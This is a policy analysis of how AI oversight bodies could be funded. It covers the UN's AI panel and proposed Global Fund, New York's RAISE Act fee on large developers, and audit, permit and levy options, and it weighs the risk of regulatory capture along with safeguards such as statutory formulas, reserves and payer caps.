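The UN has a new scientific panel on AI and has proposed a fund to help poorer countries use the technology. Neither can charge companies, and both depend on donations or existing UN staff. The closest thing to a compulsory levy on AI developers is a New York law that takes effect in January 2027. Proposals for an international charge mostly lack detail, and several were designed to limit AI development or share its profits rather than to pay for a regulator.

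### How the UN pays for its work on AI

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 experts serve in a personal capacity for three years and produce one main report a year. The Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) asks the Secretary-General to arrange staff support "within existing resources and mandates", so it provided no new money for the panel. The document also encourages governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to make voluntary contributions, which must be public.

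Existing resources were already shrinking. *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part* (Mishra and Manger, 2025) describes the UN's digital technology office as having only a handful of posts and relying heavily on voluntary funding, and calls for clear and consistent rules for vetting donors. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, member states did not want that office alone to support the UN's AI panel, and turned instead to the many UN agencies that work on AI. Those agencies compete with one another for donors' money.

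The panel is also exposed to the dispute over UN dues. The United Nations reported that the United States called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and asked for a recorded vote. Late American dues reduce the resources the panel is supposed to share, whether or not American officials intend that.

The proposed Global Fund for AI would be much larger. In a 2025 report on financing, the United Nations suggested an initial $1 billion to $3 billion to give the least equipped countries basic skills, data, computing power and AI models over two to four years. Most of the money would come from voluntary contributions by governments and philanthropies. A steering committee that included donors would guide the spending, and independent panels would assess projects. Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity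 building* lists other options, including bonds backed by donors' pledges, which would let the money be spent sooner, and debt forgiveness for countries that commit to building AI capacity.

The report also suggests that large technology platforms could donate between 0.01 and 0.05 per cent of the value of certain transactions. Raising $3 billion would take $6 trillion of transactions at the higher rate and $30 trillion at the lower. The report describes this as a donation, not a tax, but cites as an encouraging example the airline ticket charge that supports Unitaid, a global health agency. That charge has raised more than $2.5 billion since 2006, or roughly $130 million a year, largely because governments such as France's made it compulsory. Platforms could stop donating at any time, so Unitaid's record is weak evidence of how much they would give.

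UN Secretary-General António Guterres adopted the $3 billion target in February 2026. In remarks published by the United Nations, he called it less than 1 per cent of a single technology company's annual revenue, which is true only of the few companies with revenue above $300 billion. In July he promised that recommendations would come soon, according to Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) shows that the fund was still only a proposal in late November. Guterres leaves office at the end of December.

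Interest in a body with more authority is growing. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most capable AI and raised the possibility of an international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). At a summit in Barbados two months later, Guterres urged countries to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that the summit's call to action asked governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in poorer countries.

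Donations suit a grant-making fund better than they suit an overseer. A fund that loses donors can make fewer grants, but an overseer that relies on donations may hesitate to rule against a donor's interests. Curl argues that an AI body will almost certainly upset the United States or China at some point, and so should be able to do its core work even if all voluntary contributions stopped.

### New York's charge on large AI developers

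New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Section 1428 makes them pay for the office that administers the law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

A company owes the charge if it has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. Companies that only use, host or license other developers' models do not count as frontier developers, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. A bank that builds a customer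 service tool on another company's model therefore pays nothing, and neither does a start-up that trains a very large model before it has much revenue.

Each large developer must file a statement naming its owners and contacts, and renew it at least every two years. New York's Department of Financial Services then bills the developers for the full cost of administering the act, including overheads. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing and paying. The charge therefore resembles a licence fee, although the state does not examine models before release.

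The penalties are mild for companies of this size. Failing to file costs $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, and a company that does not pay its share can be charged an amount equal to what it owes. The ban on operating without paying is a much stronger threat, at least in principle.

#### How the state might divide the bill

The act requires "pro rata shares" but doesn't specify what they should be proportional to. The new office may adopt rules to settle this, and its choice could greatly affect what each company owes. Suppose the office costs $6 million a year and three companies qualify, with revenues of $50 billion, $9 billion and $1 billion. Each would owe $2 million if the shares were equal, but they would owe $5 million, $900,000 and $100,000 respectively if the shares were proportional to revenue.

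The same department already divides the cost of supervising cryptocurrency companies among them. CryptoSlate describes a rule that classes them as small, medium or large by the value they hold for customers and the number of transactions they carry out in New York. An AI rule could use similar bands for revenue, users or compute. The office would be wise to put its formula in a formal rule, given the court ruling on the European Commission's platform fee.

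The size of the first bills is unclear. The act contains no figure, and the office, known as DIGIT, announced its first full-time employee only in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). It opened registration in November, and developers have until 1 January to register (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). To take invented figures, if ten companies shared a $10 million budget, the average bill would be $1 million, which is 0.2 per cent of revenue for the smallest company that could qualify and a negligible share for the largest. A small office that mainly reads reports is unlikely to cost its payers much more than this.

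The total charge depends on the office's costs, so DIGIT earns nothing extra when a company releases another model. This avoids one of the worst features of regulators' fees. DIGIT also has no reason to want a larger industry, except that more companies would share the bill.

The greater risk to the money comes from the federal government. Spangler reports that President Trump's executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. If a court struck down the whole act or Congress overrode it, the charge would disappear.

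An international body would need its members to compel payment. At the Barbados summit, French president Emmanuel Macron argued that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call, a voluntary declaration on AI safety, before entering markets. Governments could likewise make paying for an international inspector a condition of market access, provided enough of them acted together.

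### What an AI body might cost

Curl estimated costs by looking at the budgets of 20 existing international organisations and grouping them by what they do.

| Function of the AI body | Estimated yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Building scientific consensus | $5 million to $50 million |
| Coordinating policy | $50 million to $500 million |
| Enforcing standards | $50 million to $500 million |
| Managing systemic risks and crises | $100 million to $1 billion |
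| Joint research | $1 billion to $10 billion |
| Sharing AI's benefits | $1 billion to $10 billion |

Most of these ranges span a factor of ten, so they are useful mainly for separating cheap functions from expensive ones. The examples run from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which spends about $10 million a year, to the International Space Station, on which governments spend $3 billion a year. Budgets also differed widely among national bodies doing similar work on AI. When Curl wrote in 2024, Britain's AI safety institute had £100 million and the American one had $10 million.

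Existing bodies can be poor models for funding an AI body. The climate panel relies on unpaid scientists and publishes its full assessments every five to seven years. AI changes faster, and Curl thinks an equivalent body would have to pay its experts. The UN's scientific panel on AI must report every year, so its experience may soon show whether he is right.

Curl also doubts that money is always the main obstacle. More funding would not make AI's future much easier to predict. It also would not persuade a government that controls vital chip technology to defer to an international inspector when that government and a few allies can set the rules themselves. A secure income protects only a body that already has some authority.

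A body that tested advanced models and enforced standards might plausibly cost $200 million a year, well within Curl's range, and the proposals can be compared against that figure.

### Audit fees

Curl suggests that an AI body could charge companies for audits. He cites a US Chamber of Commerce estimate that an AI audit can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and counts about 45 companies with the resources to build their own large models. If countries required each of them to undergo a $200,000 audit, the fees would bring in $9 million a year, which Curl rounds up to $10 million.

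Fees of $9 million would cover 4.5 per cent of a $200 million budget. To cover all of it, each of the 45 companies would have to pay about $4.4 million. This is about twice the average of $2.2 million that, according to Curl, American listed companies spend on complying with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's financial reporting requirements. The largest AI companies could easily afford it, but some of the others might struggle.

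Even the $9 million is a gross figure. If an audit costs the full $200,000 to carry out, the fee leaves nothing for investigating incidents, writing standards or running the organisation. An AI body could charge more than its costs, as WIPO does for patent applications, but the extra would in effect be a levy, and companies could reasonably ask why their audits cost so much.

Charging only for the most capable models would require far higher fees. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, a 2025 proposal discussed below, estimated that only a few companies could carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. Five companies with two runs each would need ten audits a year. At $200,000 each, these audits would raise $2 million, or 1 per cent of the budget. Covering the whole budget would require a fee of $20 million per audit.

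Curl treats audit fees as a supplement, which seems right. Member governments would still owe most of the money in his scheme. If they covered the remaining $191 million under the UN's 22 per cent ceiling on any one member's share, the largest contributor would owe $42 million a year, and the body would have the same problem as the UN with members withholding their dues.

He proposes two ways to make such dues easier to accept. The formula could reflect what each member gets out of the organisation, such as its share of the researchers in a joint research body. At CERN, the European physics laboratory, Italy would then pay more than Germany, because Italians make up 16.1 per cent of the personnel and Germans 9.3 per cent. The body could also agree on payment plans with members in difficulty, as CERN did with Greece in 2011, while cutting off computing resources or model evaluations for members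 that refused to pay. Both ideas might reduce accidental arrears, but they would do little about a powerful government that withholds money deliberately and can evaluate models for itself.

### Permits and licences

In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph proposes a market in permits to use compute. A regulator would decide which training runs were risky enough to need a permit and limit the total compute for those runs in a given period. Developers would buy permits at auction and could trade them. Random audits and rising penalties would discourage cheating.

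A developer's need for permits would depend on safety as well as size. Independent evaluators would assess its safeguards, and their findings would set a multiplier:

permits needed = compute used × risk multiplier

Suppose a permit covers one unit of compute and costs $2 million. Two developers each plan a run of 10 units. One has strong safeguards and a multiplier of 0.8, so it needs 8 permits and pays $16 million. The other has a multiplier of 1.5, so it needs 15 permits and pays $30 million. Better safeguards would save the second developer up to $14 million, which could pay for a lot of safety work.

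Christoph would spend the auction money on auditing and testing in countries that cannot yet do it, and he does not propose using it to run the regulator. Keeping the two separate has some merit because auction income is hard to predict. Selling 100 permits at $2 million each would raise $200 million. If the regulator cut the limit to 80, the price would have to rise to $2.5 million to raise the same amount. Companies desperate to train might pay that, and the tighter limit would then not reduce revenue. But if the regulator issued too many permits, or the industry had a bad year, the price could collapse. Christoph acknowledges that prices collapsed in the early years of the European Union's carbon market, which had handed out too many permits.

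The multiplier would also give a regulator funded by auction income an incentive to issue harsh safety ratings, since these would make companies bid for more permits. The US patent office has the opposite incentive, to approve applications, which is perhaps more dangerous, but companies would still have reason to distrust the ratings. Paying the evaluators from a source other than the auctions would help.

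A more drastic proposal would charge companies for building capacity rather than using it. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) discusses "Plan A", a scenario by Larsen and colleagues in which countries agree to cap their production of robots and compute, and auction permits to build them. The money would go to the public as a "Citizen's Dividend". Because companies would pay before they built anything, the charge would be relatively hard to evade, especially if governments confined AI-run industry to special zones and monitored them closely. Funding a regulator would take only a tiny share of the dividend, but reaching such an ambitious agreement would be harder than paying for the regulator.

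Licensing needs less administration. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that only developers who accept oversight should be allowed to train potentially risky systems. The compute threshold for scrutiny would start at 10²⁶ operations and rise over time, so that the rules always affected only a few systems. Access to the latest AI chips could depend on taking part in the scheme.

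Governments could attach a fee to such licences. Control of chips would be a strong way to enforce it, because a country that let its companies stop paying might lose its supply. But the countries that make and export the chips would hold that power, so the body would depend on their willingness to use it. If ten training runs were licensed a year, each would have to bring in $20 million to support a body that costs $200 million a year. The fee should be due when a company applies, because a fee owed only on approval would give the licensing body the same reason to be lenient that the patent office had.

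### Levies on revenue, training or chips

A levy can spread the cost according to the size of each company, which makes a $200 million budget look small. The calculation is simple:

levy rate = yearly budget ÷ levy base

The table's figure for chips is Nvidia's data-centre sales in the financial year ending January 2025, about $115 billion. Those sales have since grown, and other companies also sell AI chips, so the true rate would be lower. The other bases are round numbers chosen to show the calculation, not estimates of the 2026 market.

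| Levy base | Size of base | Rate that raises $200 million |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from AI products | $100 billion (assumed) | 0.2 per cent |
| Spending on training | $20 billion (assumed) | 1 per cent |
| Compute used in training | 20 runs of 10²⁷ operations (assumed) | $1 million per 10²⁶ operations |
| Sales of AI chips | $115 billion (Nvidia, 2024–25) | 0.17 per cent |

If AI revenue were $400 billion instead, the rate would fall to 0.05 per cent. On any of these bases, the charge would be too small to change what companies build. The best base is therefore the one that is hardest to dispute or avoid and that least influences the body's decisions.

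| Basis of charge | Ease of measurement | Likely ways to avoid it | Stability | Effect if the body restricts training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of audits | Very easy | Staying below the threshold | Depends on the number of models | Falls with fewer models, rises with more checks on each |
| Revenue | Easy for whole companies, hard for AI alone | Bundling products, shifting sales between affiliates | Fairly good | Falls slowly |
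| Training spending | Needs detailed accounting rules | Relabelling costs | Poor | Falls quickly |
| Training compute | Good with access to records | Splitting runs, training abroad | Poor, and likely to grow fast | Falls quickly |
| Chip sales | Good, since there are few sellers | Smuggling, buying from makers outside the scheme | Poor | Falls as orders shrink |
| Auctioned permits | As for training compute | As for training compute | Poor | Could rise or fall |

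#### Measurement

Compute has attracted attention as a basis for regulation partly because computers record how much is used. Christoph points out that cloud companies already track each chip's use by the hour. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) describes training compute as easy to measure, possible for outsiders to check, and a fair indication of a developer's resources. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) agrees that it is relatively easy to measure, but calls it a very imperfect proxy for risk and warns against basing high-stakes decisions directly on it.

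If compute is a poor guide to danger, that matters less for a levy than for a safety rule, because a rule based on compute may miss a dangerous model, while a levy will only charge some companies a little too much. The oil funds also charge by the tonne, even though a tonne on a well-run tanker is less likely to be spilled.

If the body charged a fixed price per operation and companies doubled their compute use every year, its income would double every year too, whatever its needs. Its members would have to keep cutting the price, and companies would lobby them each time.

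Revenue is more familiar to tax authorities and auditors, but the share that comes from AI is hard to determine. When a company adds a chatbot to its office software and raises the price by 10 per cent, it can argue that all, some or none of the increase is AI revenue. New York's $500 million test avoids this dispute by counting the gross revenue of the developer and all its affiliates. A levy on the same basis would be difficult to manipulate but crude, because a search company would pay partly on its advertising revenue.

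Spending on training is probably the hardest levy base to measure, because the same engineers and chips may train models and serve customers on the same day, and the company decides how to record the cost.

#### Splitting runs and moving abroad

Any threshold gives companies a reason to stay just below it. If a flat charge of $10 million applied to every run above 10²⁶ operations, a company planning a run slightly above the threshold could avoid the whole charge by cutting the run by 1 or 2 per cent. Charging only for operations above the threshold removes most of that incentive. At $1 million per 10²⁶ operations, the charge for a run 1 per cent above the threshold would be $10,000.

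Companies might also divide one large run into several smaller ones, as Christoph warns. The RAISE Act partly addresses this by adding the compute used for later fine-tuning and other major changes to that of the original run, so companies cannot stay under the threshold by splitting one model's training into stages. A developer might still train several smaller models and combine them in one product. *Training Compute Thresholds* lists difficulty of circumvention among compute's advantages. This is more convincing for a run several times the threshold, which a company could not shrink enough without making a worse model, than for one near the threshold.

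Thresholds also differ from place to place. The EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵ operations to identify models that may pose systemic risks, a tenth of New York's figure. An international levy would need a single definition, or companies would owe money for the same model in one country but not in another.

Companies can move training out of member countries more easily than they can move their customers, so a levy on compute used within those countries would reward them for building their next data centres elsewhere. New York's law covers models that operate in the state, wherever the company trained them, and an international levy could likewise cover models that operate in member countries.

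Chips are easier to track because few companies make the most advanced ones. Curl notes that Japan, the Netherlands and the United States dominate the supply chain. A levy at the point of sale would need only a few collectors, much as the oil funds bill a limited number of large receivers. But those three governments would have to agree, and buyers would have another reason to turn to chipmakers in other countries. A sales levy would also miss the chips companies already own, which they could use to train models for years.

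#### What happens when the body says no

An AI body may one day have to stop a training run or limit the total amount of training. If doing so reduces its income, its managers have a reason to hesitate.

In the example above, a 1 per cent levy on $20 billion of training spending raises $200 million. If the body ordered a pause that halved this spending for a year, it would lose $100 million just when it needed inspectors to check compliance. Revenue from a levy on chip sales would fall more slowly, but companies that could not train would eventually cancel orders.

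Revenue would be a more stable base for the levy. Companies could keep selling their existing models during a pause of a year or two, so the pause might slow the base's growth without shrinking it much. A ban on selling a popular model would reduce revenue more, but customers would probably switch to other models, whose sales would also be subject to the levy.

Fixing the total in law instead of the rate would remove most of the conflict. Members could approve a $200 million budget and divide it among companies according to their figures for the previous year, much as the oil funds do. The body would still collect $200 million during the pause. The following year, the rate on training spending would rise to 2 per cent of the remaining $10 billion, which companies could still afford. If nearly all training stopped for several years, there would be almost no training spending left to charge,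 but a levy based on revenue could continue.

A fixed total also keeps the body's income from rising with the industry. With a fixed rate, its income would double whenever the industry doubled, and its staff might come to welcome growth they were supposed to check.

The most workable levy therefore seems to be one that divides an annually approved budget among developers according to their previous year's revenue. As in New York, only developers above the compute threshold would have to pay. A serious weakness is that a company could pose a large risk while reporting little revenue if it kept its most powerful models for its own use or gave them away. A minimum charge for every developer above the threshold would partly address this. For example, a minimum of $1 million from each of forty developers would cover a fifth of the budget regardless of their sales.

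A levy on revenue would also suit governments that cannot persuade the United States to join, because they could charge companies on sales to their own residents wherever the companies train their models. If the participating countries accounted for 40 per cent of $100 billion in AI revenue, a levy of 0.5 per cent would raise the full $200 million. Companies would probably pay that rather than give up those markets, though the American government might retaliate on their behalf, as it threatened to do over the shipping charge.

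## Whether AI companies would control a body they paid for, and what could prevent it

A levy on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, would have few payers. Curl's count of 45 well-resourced companies is probably too high, because a legal definition can cover far fewer. California's AI safety law, SB 53, reserves some duties for developers that pass the same compute and revenue thresholds as in New York's act (Future of Privacy Forum, *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart*, 2026). *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that only two companies devoted to developing models had revenue above $1 billion a year: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Google, Meta and a few other large companies with AI divisions would probably qualify too, so perhaps five to ten companies would pay.

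### How concentrated the payers would be

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) puts Anthropic's annualised revenue, meaning recent sales projected over a year, at about $81 billion. OpenAI's was $50 billion, Mills (2026) reported that month in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*. If only these two companies paid, in proportion to revenue, the concentration index would be 0.53. That overstates the concentration, because Google and others also earn money from AI. According to an estimate relayed by You and Bye, the whole generative AI market was approaching $200 billion a year in August. On a total of $200 billion, Anthropic would pay about 40 per cent and OpenAI 25 per cent, and the index would be at least 0.23.

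Compute is spread a little more evenly. In *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), the research group Epoch AI estimates how much of it five leading developers were using at the end of 2025. By the median estimates, OpenAI had 28 per cent of their combined total, Google DeepMind 26, Anthropic 19, Meta 16 and SpaceXAI, the AI arm of SpaceX, 10. The margins of error are wide, and Google DeepMind may well have had more than OpenAI.

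A charge on the owners of AI chips would fall on different companies, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute and that all Chinese companies together own just over 5 per cent. Epoch AI also estimates that Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

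| Basis of the levy | Companies counted | Largest share | Concentration index |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI revenue | Anthropic and OpenAI only | 62 per cent | 0.53 |
| All revenue, with Alphabet at $400 billion and Meta at $200 billion (assumed) | Alphabet, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI | 55 per cent | 0.39 |
| Compute used | Five developers | 28 per cent | 0.22 |
| AI chips owned | Five large owners and many small ones | 25 per cent | Roughly 0.12 to 0.17 |
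| Invented example | Five developers | 40 per cent | 0.285 |

The calculations below use an invented example in which five developers pay shares of 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5 per cent. Their concentration index is about the same as for three or four equal payers. ICANN's index is at most about 0.15 and that of WIPO's patent applicants is below 0.01, so an AI body funded this way would have a more concentrated group of payers than either.

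The index also wrongly treats the companies as independent of one another. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes Anthropic's agreement to rent one data centre and part of another from xAI (now part of SpaceX) for up to $15 billion a year. Anthropic also rents chips from Google, a competitor. Companies that do this much business together could probably agree on a common position towards a regulator. There may also be fewer of them in future. In a deliberately simple illustration by Epoch AI, the two largest developers start with a fifth of the world's AI compute and grow a third faster than the total. Within five years they hold about 80 per cent of it.

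AI developers and compute are concentrated in the United States. All five developers in Epoch AI's estimates are American. According to *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), the United States controls about 75 per cent of AI compute, China 15 per cent and the EU 5 per cent. Those shares give a concentration index of about 0.59, nearly four times the figure for WIPO's applications by country.

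### How the companies could gain influence

An AI body would make few decisions, each worth a great deal of money. If it licensed ten training runs a year and relied on fees for approvals, one refusal would cost it a tenth of its budget. The US patent office granted patents more readily when it began to rely on fees from granted patents, even though a single patent earned it only a few thousand dollars. The director of an AI body would know what each refusal cost, and researchers would have too few decisions to test for the bias they found at the patent office.

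Some companies could also threaten to move. A developer that rents its computing power can sign its next contract in another country, and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace reports that Gulf states are offering energy and capital to attract developers. Anthropic has $900.9 billion in purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for computing capacity, which might slow a move. But Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that the large American cloud companies often build data centres abroad, so a supplier might be able to move the work without breaking a contract. The Office of Thrift Supervision was lenient with a bank that supplied at most 15 per cent of its income and could change regulators. A developer that supplied 40 per cent of an international body's income and could also leave would be far more worrying. The threat would be much weaker if the levy and the safety rules applied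 wherever a company has customers.

The companies would have little reason to bargain over the rate, because the charge would be so small. They would care more about which companies the body covers and what it may do to them. In California, for example, lawmakers narrowed SB 53 to meet opposition, according to a California State Assembly analysis. They dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold for a "large" developer from $100 million to $500 million. The higher threshold is defensible, since a company with $150 million in revenue might struggle with heavy paperwork. Dropping the audits was a bigger concession. But SB 53 did not make developers pay for a regulator, so its opponents won these changes without being fee-payers.

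Large developers might sometimes want stricter rules. Curl warns that regulating only the most capable models could raise barriers to new companies and so protect existing ones. An AI body captured this way would appear strict, and the evidence of its capture would be the companies that were never founded.

A body that needs its industry to grow would be unusually tempted to protect that growth in AI, where revenue is rising quickly. According to You and Bye, the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. A levy at a fixed percentage of that revenue would have brought in three and a half times as much money by August as in January. A body that relied on such growth to hire staff would have to dismiss them if it ever ordered a long pause in development.

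Staff may also go easy on funders without being asked. In 2003, in the last months of her term, WHO's director-general, Gro Harlem Brundtland, publicly criticised China for hiding the early spread of the disease SARS. Two years later, WHO's members adopted rules that require the director-general to report on how countries carry out their duties during outbreaks. But Daugirdas points out that the reports don't name the countries, and she thinks WHO's dependence on voluntary funding may help explain its caution. An AI body could satisfy a vague duty to report in the same way, by publishing safety results for "Developer A" and "Developer B", so its founding law should require it to name the developers.

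### How a government could control the payers

A levy on AI companies might make an international body more dependent on the US government, even though company levies are usually defended as protection against governments that refuse to pay their dues. Under the UN's scale, the United States would owe 22 per cent of the body's budget. If American companies paid the whole levy, the US government could stop all of it by forbidding them to pay.

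On a smaller scale, sanctions have already blocked payments from Iran to the oil spill funds. A government that collects the levy could also keep it, as Congress did for years with part of the patent office's fees. Abecassis and colleagues write that countries relying on American or Chinese AI could face restricted service or unfavourable terms of trade. A member state might therefore vote to weaken the body to keep its own access to the best models, regardless of how much its companies paid.

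A levy on sales inside member countries offers some protection, because the US government might hesitate to make American companies choose between obeying US orders and keeping their foreign customers. The US government could still pressure the governments collecting the levy, as it did over the shipping charge.

### The case that a levy buys little influence

The best argument against these worries is that a company gains little influence from a payment it cannot refuse. A company that supplied 40 per cent of a $200 million budget would pay $80 million, which is about 0.1 per cent of Anthropic's annualised revenue. If the company stopped paying, it would risk its right to operate to save a trivial sum. The body's staff would also have no reason to feel grateful to the company, because the law would require it to pay whether or not it liked their work.

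The oil spill funds support this view. Oil companies cover almost all of the funds' costs but have no vote, and member states still approve levies to compensate victims. The comparison is imperfect because these funds pay compensation after accidents and do not decide whether a company may sell its main product. AI companies would have a great deal at stake in that kind of decision. If a delay to a new model cost OpenAI only 5 per cent of one month's revenue, the company would lose about $210 million, more than the body's yearly budget.

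Companies would have just as much at stake if taxpayers funded the body. They would still lobby, sue, hire its staff and know more than it did about their own models, so removing company money would probably leave most of their influence in place. But paying for the body could strengthen that influence in two ways. Companies that pay have a respectable reason to complain about costs, and lawmakers may listen, as the SEC's cut to the American audit regulator's fee suggests. And because a charge that is trivial for a company is a large part of the body's income, a company could make a big difference to its budget by offering a little extra. Verisign's $20 million promise to ICANN is a cautionary example of such an offer.

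A charge fixed by law therefore seems fairly safe from the companies acting alone, but it is much less safe from the government that hosts them or from lawmakers who can change the charge.

### Safeguards

#### A formula in the law

If the law sets both the total levy and how to divide it, the body's staff have nothing to negotiate with the payers. The American accounting levy and the oil funds both work this way.

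A formula based on revenue needs a clear definition of revenue. When a customer buys AI through a cloud company, OpenAI counts only its own share of the price as revenue, while Anthropic counts the full amount, according to You and Bye. Suppose $20 billion of Anthropic's $81 billion went to cloud companies. Under a levy of $200 million shared only between the two developers, excluding that money would cut Anthropic's bill by about $14 million and raise OpenAI's by the same amount. Mills's report put OpenAI's revenue $20 billion below earlier reports, so a formula using the old figure would have charged OpenAI about $16 million too much. The law should require audited yearly accounts and state how to count sales through other companies. Otherwise the first bills will probably end up in court, as the European Commission's fees on Meta and TikTok did.

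Lawmakers can also repeal a formula, or freeze a cash limit while inflation erodes its value. An international treaty is harder to change, which protects the formula from companies but also makes mistakes harder to correct.

#### Collection by states or a separate agency

A separate collector, like those used for the American accounting levies, keeps disputes about money away from the people who judge the models. A national tax office can also seize assets from a company that refuses to pay.

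Having governments collect the money would only partly separate the body from the AI companies that fund it, because inspectors at a body with five payers would still know who they were. It would also let governments delay or divert the money. The countries where customers live would be safer collectors than the country where the developers have their headquarters, because no single government would then handle most of the income. Each collecting government should have to pass on the money within a fixed period, and the body should publish the names of those that are late.

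#### Charges that do not depend on the outcome

A company should owe the same amount whether the body approves, restricts or bans its model, as with WIPO's filing fee and the American fee for submitting a new drug.

If companies pay the charge with each application, the body still earns more when they train more models. It might split one review into several, or avoid rules that would discourage applications. A fixed yearly levy, set regardless of the number of reviews, avoids this problem but must raise enough to cover a busy year.

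#### A cap on any payer's share

A cap like the UN's works well with 193 members, but would work poorly with five companies. A 20 per cent cap would force all of them to pay equal amounts whatever their size, and if one left, the other four could raise only 80 per cent of the budget.

In the invented example, a 25 per cent cap would cut the two largest companies' shares from 40 and 30 per cent to 25 per cent each. If the others made up the difference in proportion to their size, they would pay 25, 16.7 and 8.3 per cent. The index would fall from 0.285 to 0.22, but a cap meant to restrain large companies would also shift some of their costs to smaller rivals. The largest company would save $30 million, while the smallest developer's bill would rise from $10 million to almost $17 million.

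Governments could cover the difference instead. With the same cap, the companies would then pay 80 per cent of the budget and member states 20 per cent.

#### A mix of levies and dues

If a body has two kinds of income, no single group can cut off all of it. The International Telecommunication Union combines members' payments with fees, and an AI body could raise half its budget from each source. If member states paid their half according to the UN's scale of assessments, the concentration index in the example would fall from 0.285 to about 0.10.

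The mix gives less protection against the United States. If all five companies were American, the US government could block their half of the income and withhold its own 11 per cent, or 61 per cent in total. It could block all of a levy paid only by those companies, but withhold just 22 per cent of a budget funded entirely by dues. A designer who mainly feared the companies would want some government money, while one who mainly feared the US government would want mostly government money or a levy collected outside the United States. Other governments could also stop paying their dues, but they are unlikely to all stop at once.

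#### A reserve

A reserve gives the body time to find other money or win a lawsuit. Its size depends on the loss it should withstand:

reserve = payer's share × yearly spending × years to cover

If a company that supplies 40 per cent of a $200 million annual budget stops paying for two years, the body needs $160 million in reserve to replace the money. That is nearly ten months of spending, compared with reserve targets of about six months at WIPO and 16 at ICANN. If the United States banned all five companies from paying for two years, the body would need $400 million.

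The body would need less in savings if the law's funding formula let it recover one company's missing payment from the others the following year. Its savings would then have to cover only the first year, or $80 million. The other companies' bills would rise by two-thirds until the missing company resumed paying, which would give them a strong reason to complain, though they might not blame the company that stopped paying.

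A surcharge of 10 per cent on the yearly levy would take eight years to raise the $160 million reserve. The body would be most vulnerable in those years, because it would be making its first unpopular decisions. It would be better to collect the whole reserve before the body opens. $160 million is about 0.12 per cent of the combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

Payers may want their money back, so the founding rules should forbid refunds until the reserve reaches its target. Even with a full two-year reserve, a government could hold out until the money ran out.

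#### An endowment

An endowment would free the body from relying on yearly payments. If it could safely spend 4 per cent of its capital a year, it would need $5 billion to support a budget of $200 million. That is a very large sum for a public body to raise, but less than 4 per cent of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annual revenue. Nobody seems to have funded an international regulator this way. The nearest example in Curl's survey is the US Federal Reserve, but it is a central bank and acquired its assets by means no AI body would have.

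A 30 per cent fall in markets would cut what the body could safely spend from $200 million to $140 million. A fixed endowment is also a poor fit for a fast-growing field, because the work could double within a few years while the capital did not. The country where the body kept its investments could freeze them. Accepting developers' own shares as donations would be worse than a levy, because every decision that hurt a developer would also reduce the body's wealth.

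#### No seats or votes for payers

The oil funds give payers no vote, and CERN gives each member government one vote however much it contributes. An AI body should keep developers off its governing board and give them no vote on its budget, licences or staff appointments.

Denying companies a vote blocks formal control but not lobbying. WIPO's large applicants have no vote, but they can still ask their governments to speak for them. An AI body would also need developers' technical advice, perhaps more than most regulators do. It could take that advice in published submissions and hearings, and rely on a legal duty to provide access to models instead of on developers' goodwill.

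#### Rules for accepting donations

A body with a secure levy may still want money for extra projects, and accepting donations for them can undo all of these protections. Daugirdas suggests setting a minimum number of donors for each project, a limit on any one donor's share, and a list of conditions that the organisation may never accept. She also suggests that it disclose earmarks and other conditions, preferably to the public, because telling only member states would probably not lead to much action.

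A project with at least four donors and a ceiling of 30 per cent each can still have concentrated funding. Three donors could give 30 per cent each and a fourth 10 per cent, for an index of 0.28, about the same as in the five-company example.

Since 2016, WHO's rules have banned money and gifts in kind from the private sector for its work on standards. It has no equivalent ban for governments, and its staff decide case by case how to avoid depending on a single state. WHO publishes its donors' names and the amounts they give, but not the conditions attached to the money, so outsiders cannot check how well this approach works.

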